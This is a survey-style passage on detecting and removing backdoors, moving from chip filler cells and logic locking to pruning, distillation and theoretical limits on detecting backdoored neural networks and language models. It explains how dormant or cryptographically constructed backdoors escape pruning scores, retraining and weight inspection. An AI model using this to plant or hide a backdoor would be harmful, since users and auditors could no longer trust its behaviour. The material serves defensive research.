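Testing, measurement and comparison are all ways to look for a hidden circuit that is already there. Chip designers also try to keep a trojan out by leaving no room for it.

### Filling the gaps in a chip

The logic cells on a chip sit in rows of small slots called placement sites. Designers leave some sites empty, partly to make room for wiring, and a foundry could put a trojan there. Designers often put filler cells in these gaps. Many fillers steady the power supply but perform no logic, so a foundry could remove them without changing what the chip computes.

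Xiao and Tehranipoor (2013), in *BISA*, proposed filling the gaps with working logic cells that the chip can test. They called this built-in self-authentication. Xiao, Forte and Tehranipoor (2015), in *Efficient and Secure Split Manufacturing via Obfuscated Built-In Self-Authentication*, describe how it works:

1. Once the real circuit is in place, the design software fills the gaps with ordinary logic cells until no more fit.
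2. It wires these cells into small tree-shaped circuits, in which each cell feeds only one other cell. This makes a fault in any of them easier to detect.
3. In test mode, a generator on the chip sends random patterns of bits into the trees.
4. Another circuit compresses the trees' outputs into a short signature, which the tester compares with the correct one.

If the foundry removes or replaces a filler cell, some outputs should change, and so should the signature. A set of wrong outputs would produce the correct 32-bit signature by chance only about once in four billion cases.

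The extra cells add little overhead because they occupy space that was empty anyway. Their clock is off in normal use, so they draw only leakage, the small current that flows through transistors even when idle. Xiao and colleagues connect these cells to the real circuit, to make the two harder to tell apart, and add a gating mechanism to keep the cells idle.

*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that self-authentication gives full protection only if the tests cover every filler cell, which is difficult on a large chip. It fills the gaps with logic locking instead. For example, a locked gate acts as an AND gate if a secret bit is 0 and as a NAND gate (AND with its output flipped) if the bit is 1. The owner loads the secret bits after manufacture, so the foundry doesn't know what the real circuit computes. The foundry also can't simply delete the added cells, because the circuit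 needs them to work.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 benchmark designs whose layouts were 14% to 52% empty. Afterwards, the layouts were 93.6% to 99.0% full. They then tried to insert nine trojans into two of the designs, using standard industry methods for late changes to a layout. They counted an insertion as impractical if it broke too many manufacturing or timing rules.

| Type of locking gate | Empty sites removed, on average | Extra power, on average | Trojans harder to insert | Trojans impractical to insert |
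|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer | 90.3% | 18.5% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| XOR or XNOR | 89.5% | 17.7% | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Some designs would also have to run up to about 3% slower. The XOR version did better against the trojans even though it left the two designs slightly less full, so density isn't the only thing that affects resistance to trojans. Neither version kept out every trojan. Wang and colleagues say that one known trojan may need only 20 sites, and that even a very dense layout has that many left.

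Eslami, Johara and colleagues (2025) object in *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* that locking needs a tamper-proof memory for the secret bits, which is expensive and hard to obtain. Their method adds no cells but moves existing ones slightly until no unbroken stretch of 20 or more empty sites is left, with almost no increase in power use or loss of speed. But the empty space remains in smaller pieces, and Wang and colleagues had criticised an earlier scheme of this kind because a foundry could move the cells back.

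### Why a network has no empty sites

A placement site on a chip is either empty or occupied, so a designer can count the empty sites and fill them. A neural network has no empty weights to fill, because every weight takes part in the calculation from the start. Adding a circuit slightly changes many weights. The network is full only when its circuits interfere with one another so much that they cause more errors than its users will accept.

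Suppose a developer fills a network with harmless decoy circuits until the noise reaches 10% of the signal. The scaling estimate for a network 4,096 neurons wide is that this takes about 164 circuits of width 16, with four active at once. A 165th circuit would raise the noise only from 10.00% to 10.04%, so the decoys would not prevent it from being added, but they would make every ordinary calculation noisier.

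Filling spare capacity also addresses a threat that model users can already handle. Built-in self-authentication protects an honest chip designer from a dishonest foundry. The equivalent for a model is protecting an honest developer's file from later alteration, which users can already detect by comparing hashes. Filling wouldn't protect users from a supplier who trained the backdoor into the model, because that supplier would also add the decoys.

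An auditor who can't fill a network's spare capacity might still be able to empty it by removing the parts the network doesn't need for its normal work. The auditor first has to know which parts those are.

### Weights that do nothing useful

The Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured this for every connection in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The model's features pass through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide.

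They first rewrote the model as direct connections, which they call virtual weights, between things a person can interpret. For example, a virtual weight can link an input token to a feature, or a feature to a possible next token. The features came from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder and predicts the output of a block of neurons from its input.

This produced about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters. The connections from 4,096 features to 4,096 possible next tokens account for 16.8 million of them, but the model computes these from two matrices that together contain about 2.1 million numbers. It can't set each connection independently, so many of them are by-products of setting others. Those that are useless or harmful to the model are called interference weights.

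In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so it barely harms the prediction.

Turner and colleagues gave the virtual weights two scores. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight *w* that leads directly to a possible next token, it is

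effectiveness = ½ × *w*² × average of *s*² × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *s* is how active the weight's source is and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that token. The average runs over about 537 million tokens of training text.

Suppose two weights have sources that are active equally often, but one has size 2 and leads to a token with a 50% chance of coming next, while the other has size 4 and leads to a token with a one-in-a-million chance. The smaller weight is over 60,000 times as effective, because the larger one promotes a token that has almost no chance of coming next.

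Weight size alone doesn't show which weights matter. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, although for some features the largest weights were also the most useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly had already found in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that real and interference weights can overlap in size. In their simplest toy networks, the real weights matched across two training runs, but the interference weights didn't.

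Effectiveness was a much better guide for pruning, which means setting weights to zero. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text:

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 0.07 nats |

A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on a typical prediction, and 0.1 nats means about 10% less. Removing 99% of the weights damaged the model badly.

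Effectiveness declined gradually over about ten orders of magnitude, and the scores didn't divide the weights into two clear groups. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, but below them helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Roughly half of a random sample of weights had positive average helpfulness, so even this tiny model seems to have tens of millions of connections that help a little.

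### What the scores would do to a dormant circuit

Effectiveness is an average over ordinary text. If a hidden circuit never activates on that text, *s* is always zero and the circuit's outgoing weights score zero, however strong they are. The score couldn't identify the circuit, because nearly 16 million other virtual weights also scored zero in a model that nobody had tampered with. But an auditor who removed everything with a low score would also remove the circuit, even without identifying it.

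This kind of pruning works best on text without the trigger, whereas an auditor generally needs text that contains the trigger to detect a backdoor. Suppose the trigger appears once in the 537 million tokens, and a weight of size 4 then acts on a token with a probability of 50%. The weight's effectiveness is ½ × 16 × 0.25 ÷ 537 million, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The cut-off for removing 85% of the weights was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so one poisoned document in the sample could be enough to keep this part of the backdoor from being pruned.

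Turner and colleagues didn't try this on a backdoored model, and there seems to be no published test of it. Such a test would face two problems. First, a virtual weight is a product of several of the model's matrices, so removing one doesn't correspond to any edit of the original parameters. The auditor would have to deploy the expanded model, which has about 17 times as many weights as the original even after 85% pruning. Second, the transcoder doesn't reproduce the neurons' output perfectly. Turner and colleagues add the missing part back without scoring it, so a backdoor the transcoder failed to learn could remain intact.

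Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights, since the model has no use for them, but say this needs serious scrutiny. Dormant circuits are one reason for caution, because they look like interference by these scores but would have a large effect if the right input appeared.

### Pruning a model's own weights

Auditors can prune a model's original weights, neurons or layers, and researchers have tested this on backdoored models. The idea is that general abilities are spread over many parts of a network, while a backdoor learned from a narrow set of examples may be confined to a few.

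*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested five pruning methods on a large collection of backdoored language models. It measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The table shows averages for two kinds of backdoor, one that makes the model comply with harmful requests and another that makes its answers strongly negative.

| Pruning | Harmful-request backdoor works | Negative-answer backdoor works | MMLU score |
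|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 46% | 58% |
| Half the attention heads or half the neuron layers | 7–10% | about 26% | 43–45% |
| 90% of the chosen parts | not given | 61–81% | 24% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the harmful-request backdoor faded faster than general ability, but the gap is smaller than it looks. They count an MMLU score of 43–45% as about three-quarters of the original, although the models had lost around 40% of their advantage over guessing. Following a harmful request also takes some ability, so the backdoor may have weakened partly because the models had become less capable overall.

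The negative-answer backdoor lost about 43% of its strength when half the parts were removed, roughly as much as general ability did. It became stronger when 90% were removed and the models were only guessing. This increase may reflect the scoring more than the backdoor, because another language model judged whether the answers were negative, and it may have misjudged the output of a badly damaged model.

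Superposition would explain why pruning often fails. In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), removing the least active neurons left a backdoor largely intact, because the backdoor used neurons that also did normal work.

The best choice of what to prune may also depend on the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compared six ways of removing the least informative attention heads without knowing the trigger. A gradient-based method worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but two others did better when it was a writing style. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know which method to pick.

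In TrojAI, pruning harmed clean models too. Reese and colleagues report a test on traffic-sign classifiers in which triggers still worked 24% of the time after pruning, and clean models were only 51% accurate. With a method that corrected suspicious activations while the model ran, triggers worked 7% of the time and clean models were 98% accurate. However, its designers had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them with known trojans, and it leaves the backdoor's weights in place.

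### Distillation and further training

Distillation trains a second model to imitate the suspect model on clean data, like the imitating model in the previous section. The second model can do this without learning a dormant backdoor, but it may keep one that is already in its starting weights. Starting from random weights avoids this but requires a lot of training. Distillation can still weaken an inherited backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite a method that neutralised trojans in image models using 5% of the clean training data.

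Continuing to train the suspect network on clean data takes less compute, but it may leave a fully dormant circuit intact because the circuit's gradients are zero. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, barely weakens such a circuit. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight loses one part in a million per step, or about 1% after 10,000 steps. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* notes that some backdoors survive ordinary fine-tuning. A backdoor that shares neurons with ordinary tasks is more vulnerable, because training for those tasks changes the shared neurons.

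Some TrojAI teams therefore disrupted the model on purpose before repairing it. One method, selective amnesia, retrains a classifier on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both its proper task and the trojan, then restores the proper task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Another method overwrites the classifier's final layer with a fixed symmetrical pattern and retrains the rest of the network around it. A third, MergeGuard, comes closest to emptying spare capacity. It simplifies the functions between some layers until neighbouring layers can merge into one, which removed up to 15% of the parameters in transformers without reducing accuracy.

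Reese and colleagues call the first two methods promising, but they conclude that removing a trojan completely without damaging normal performance is an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. None of these methods comes with a mathematical guarantee. In the experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the removal succeeded.

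Removal is easier to direct and verify if the auditor has already found the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes the trigger is known and describes a method that edits the weights so that the model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. The method requires neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

### The cost to rare abilities

Auditors who don't know the trigger have to remove parts of the network based on how rarely they are used, and many rarely used parts are legitimate. For example, a model may be able to translate a language that hardly appears in the test text, or give the treatment for an unusual poison. The effectiveness formula gives a connection that serves such an ability the same score as one that serves a backdoor, if both are active equally often and change the predictions equally.

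Average loss wouldn't reveal the damage. Suppose an ability matters on one token in 100,000, and losing it raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, which makes the correct answer about 150 times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats. A model could lose 200 such abilities before the average rose by 0.01 nats, the increase caused by removing 70% of the virtual weights in Turner and colleagues' model. Some of the lost abilities might be safeguards, such as refusing a dangerous request that users seldom make.

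An auditor could protect rare abilities by listing the ones worth keeping, adding examples of each to the test text, and removing only what still scored low. This is realistic for a model with a narrow job, such as classifying traffic signs. But nobody could write a complete list for a general-purpose language model, and users would discover that an ability was missing only when they needed it.

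## What has been proved about the limits of detection?

Pruning and retraining come without guarantees, as do the searches and measurements auditors use to look for backdoors. Theorists have worked out what some methods could guarantee in principle, which depends heavily on who chooses the trigger and how much computing time the defender has.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat the problem as a game. It uses functions that take a string of bits and answer 0 or 1. Both players know which class of functions the attacker has to choose from, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game goes as follows:

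1. The attacker picks an original function *f* from the class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, but it may disagree with *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with an ordinary random input, or *f\** with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

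The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs from the distribution. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is *ε*-defendable with confidence 1 − *δ* if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

The defender sees the input, so the game models a monitor that checks each input as the model runs. An auditor who inspects a model before anyone uses it has a harder task.

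The random trigger is essential. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that answers 1 on the trigger and a backdoored function that answers 1 on a random other input. Whichever function the defender received, they would almost always see a 1 in some random place and be given an unrelated input on which the function answers 0, so no strategy could do better than guessing.

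### Rarer backdoors are easier to defend against

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, the functions that output 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 for the rest form a class with VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either output, but with two numbers, no threshold gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger.

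For a class of VC dimension *d* and a backdoor that may change a fraction *ε* of answers, Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender's best achievable confidence is at least 1 − 15*dε* and at most 1 − (*d* − 1)*ε*/2, or one half where these formulas give less. With *d* = 100, a defender can catch a backdoor that changes one answer in 100,000 with at least 98.5% confidence. If the attacker may change one answer in 100, the defender can't guarantee more than 50.5% confidence.

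Rare triggers are easier to catch in this game, even though ordinary tests miss them, because the defender already has the input and only needs to know what the original function would have answered. The defender draws about 1/(5*ε*) random inputs (20,000 in the first example) and labels them with the suspect function. A learning algorithm then predicts the answer for the input in question from these labels alone. The defender repeats this with fresh sets of inputs and raises the alarm if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer. Each set has at most a 20% chance of containing a changed answer, so most of the predictions come from data without the backdoor.

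The method described earlier, in which a second model imitates a suspect on harmless text, relies on a similar idea. Large neural networks, however, have enormous VC dimensions. If the VC dimension *d* were a billion, the guarantee would beat guessing only for backdoors that change fewer than one answer in 30 billion. A backdoor triggered by a random five-token phrase would be rare enough, but nobody could run the defence because the theorem's learning algorithm takes exponential time.

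Christiano and colleagues also describe a strategy that averages over functions close to the suspect one and has almost the same guarantee. They are more hopeful that this version could work in practice, because a defender might approximate it by slightly varying the model's weights instead of retraining from scratch.

### Defenders with limited time

A class is efficiently defendable if the defender's running time grows only polynomially with the input length and 1/*δ*, provided *ε* is small enough. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the same voting strategy.

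The reverse is false. In the counterexample, each function gives random-looking answers on every input except one, whose answer is set separately in the function's description. Nobody could learn the random-looking answers from a manageable number of examples, but the defender can read the description and check whether the input in question is the special one. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is contrived.

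At the other extreme, they prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits is not efficiently defendable. Even when given the trigger, an efficient defender can do little better than guess. The question is open for shallower circuits.

Decision trees are a more natural class in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender counts the bits read and raises the alarm if there are too many.

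Suppose all 40-bit inputs are equally likely, trees have at most 100 leaves, and the defender accepts a 1% chance of error. The defender then rejects any input that reaches its leaf after 14 or more questions. A leaf that deep receives at most one input in 16,384, so even 100 such leaves would receive only about 0.6% of inputs, which keeps false alarms rare.

The rule also catches the backdoor, as long as *ε* is below one in 100 million. Every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both the original tree and the backdoored one gets a changed answer. If both leaves were at most 13 questions deep, at least one input in 67 million (2²⁶) would reach both, which is more than the attacker may change. Because the trigger is random, its leaf in the original tree is probably at most 13 questions deep. If so, its leaf in the backdoored tree must be at least 14 questions deep.

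This check takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence, because it looks at how the function computed its output, and they have few other examples. An obvious extension to logical formulas, flagging inputs that produce rare combinations of values at the gates, can fail. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, yet every gate receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. A trigger can therefore work without the rare signals that chip tests like MERO rely on. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare condition, so a defence might start with that.

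### How to read the undetectability results

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can contain backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for more practical networks. The newer proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the statistical problem of telling whether a cloud of data points is slightly stretched along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

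Searching a list of features is also an efficient inspection in this sense, so a better sparse autoencoder or weight decomposition wouldn't help with the networks the theorems cover.

The theorems are much narrower than their summaries might suggest. Both assume an attacker who deliberately constructs or edits the weights. The 2022 result for an auditor with full access to the weights applies to networks with a single hidden layer and random weights. Choudhary and colleagues extend it to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers, but they place the backdoor in the final fully connected layers and don't cover language models.

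They also had to decide what counts as clean, because nobody can describe mathematically which weights ordinary training is likely to produce. Their standard is the original classifier with small random changes to its weights. An auditor with the original file would see that the weights had changed, but couldn't efficiently tell whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor. The auditor could still reject any file with unexplained changes. On one standard set of images, the backdoored classifiers were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which a careful buyer might notice.

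Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to auditors with unlimited computing time. The proof requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs from a limited range. Every network of this kind, whether or not it was trained honestly, gives nearly identical outputs for some pairs of very different inputs. The backdoor is the dishonest trainer's knowledge of how to find these pairs, so the network contains no extra circuit for an auditor to detect.

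An undetectable backdoor can still give its owner no real advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this is true of one of the 2022 constructions, because an outsider can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more than the owner's do.

### Would ordinary training hide things this well?

These theorems show that certain hard-to-inspect networks exist, but not that training produces them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) acknowledges that it lacks a full proof of undetectability for trained networks, again because the distribution of trained weights is unknown.

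*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a positive reason to doubt that training could hide a rule so completely. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. Those labels have to teach the model to recognise triggers, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a recogniser that works as well as the attacker's. If the attacker's model typically misses 2% of triggers and misfires on 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy should do about the same.

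Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoor and the defender's reconstruction of it improved together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The same reasoning suggests that ordinary training, though it isn't poisoning, can't easily teach a model a cryptographically hard rule from examples. But an auditor of an unknown model can't use the reconstruction, because it requires labelled examples of the trigger, which the auditor doesn't have. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists, removing it, or finding one that someone wrote directly into the weights.

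Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction in their proof, but could well produce a network that is hard to understand in a looser sense. They suggest that access to the training process might make up for this difficulty. They distrust defences against deceptive alignment that relearn the function, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

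### What a certificate of absence could cover

If an efficient test passes 90% of the honest networks covered by an undetectability theorem, it must also pass close to 90% of the backdoored ones, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. An efficient test that never passed a backdoored network would have to reject nearly all the honest ones. So no efficient inspection of the weights alone can usefully certify that one of these networks has no backdoor.

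This leaves two ways to get a certificate. A developer could build the model in a restricted form that is easier to check, or the auditor could use evidence from outside the weights, such as a verified training transcript. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) concludes that testing only a model's outputs can't give worst-case guarantees when its behaviour may depend on a hidden context. The paper adds that its bounds concern worst-case constructions, whereas practical defences exploit the structure of particular backdoors.

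Proving absence can also be hard for the more basic reason that an auditor has to rule out every possible prompt, whereas to confirm that a particular prompt makes a program reveal a secret, the auditor only has to run it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) studies the further problem of deciding whether some small modification would make a program safe on all prompts of limited length while preserving its required answers. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so most complexity theorists believe it is harder than puzzles like Sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check. But this too is a worst-case result, and particular programs may be easy to certify.

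A certificate could also offer a narrower guarantee. *ServeGuard* (2026) tries to confine hidden changes rather than detect them, and defines confinement relative to a monitor that the parties declare publicly. Such a certificate would cover only what that monitor is meant to protect.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The paper compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs first. The method adapts a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs.

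Suppose a model is meant to multiply its input by a fixed number, modulo 101, but an attacker has corrupted its answer for 7. It is right on the other 100 possible inputs. To find the answer for 7, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the model about 7 + *u* and about *u*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question on its own is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs, so the attacker can't target it. The result is right at least 98% of the time, and if the user repeats the process with new random numbers, the majority answer is very unlikely to be wrong. The user can therefore get the right answer for 7 without ever learning that the model's own answer was corrupted.

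The general guarantee is that the user ends up with essentially the same answers whichever model the supplier delivered, backdoored or not, provided two conditions hold. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with random examples. The true relationship between inputs and answers must also have a known kind of structure, which the user usually has to assume.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the guarantee for three kinds of structure, with inputs spread evenly over a known range. For a linear relationship, the user picks two random points on a line through the input and extrapolates from the readings there. If the points are 8 and 9 units from the input, the answer is nine times the first reading minus eight times the second. This magnifies errors, so if each reading is off by 0.1, the answer can be off by 1.7.

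The magnification grows with the number of input variables, *n*. In the basic version, the model's error must be at most 1/(20*n*) of the error the user will accept. With 1,000 variables and an acceptable error of 1, the model must be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. In return, the number of questions doesn't grow with *n*, and the user needs no further training examples. For polynomials of degree *k*, the magnification grows roughly like (*nk*²)^*k*, which is about 16 million for 1,000 variables and degree 2, ignoring constants.

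The third kind is Fourier-heavy functions on bits. Any function on bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether a chosen group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. In a Fourier-heavy function, every nonzero weight has size at least *τ*. Small decision trees are examples. The method uses the suspect model only to find which parities have nonzero weights, then estimates those weights from trusted data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the attacker can't influence the result. But the suspect model's average squared error must be at most *τ*²/36, or about 0.0003 for *τ* = 0.1.

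Here the user gets a whole clean model, whereas the linear and polynomial methods correct one answer at a time. For some of these functions, cleaning a suspect model is much faster than any known way to learn a new one.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that without such structure, when the right answer to one question reveals nothing about the others, cleaning the model takes about as many examples as learning from scratch. They leave open whether real-world data often has a suitable structure, and nobody has identified one for the text that language models predict.

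Choudhary and colleagues argue that researchers should put more effort into methods like this, which neutralise backdoors without first identifying them. But like pruning, these methods can remove legitimate behaviour. If the true relationship is linear with a few exceptions, the corrected answers will follow the line and lose those exceptions along with any backdoor.
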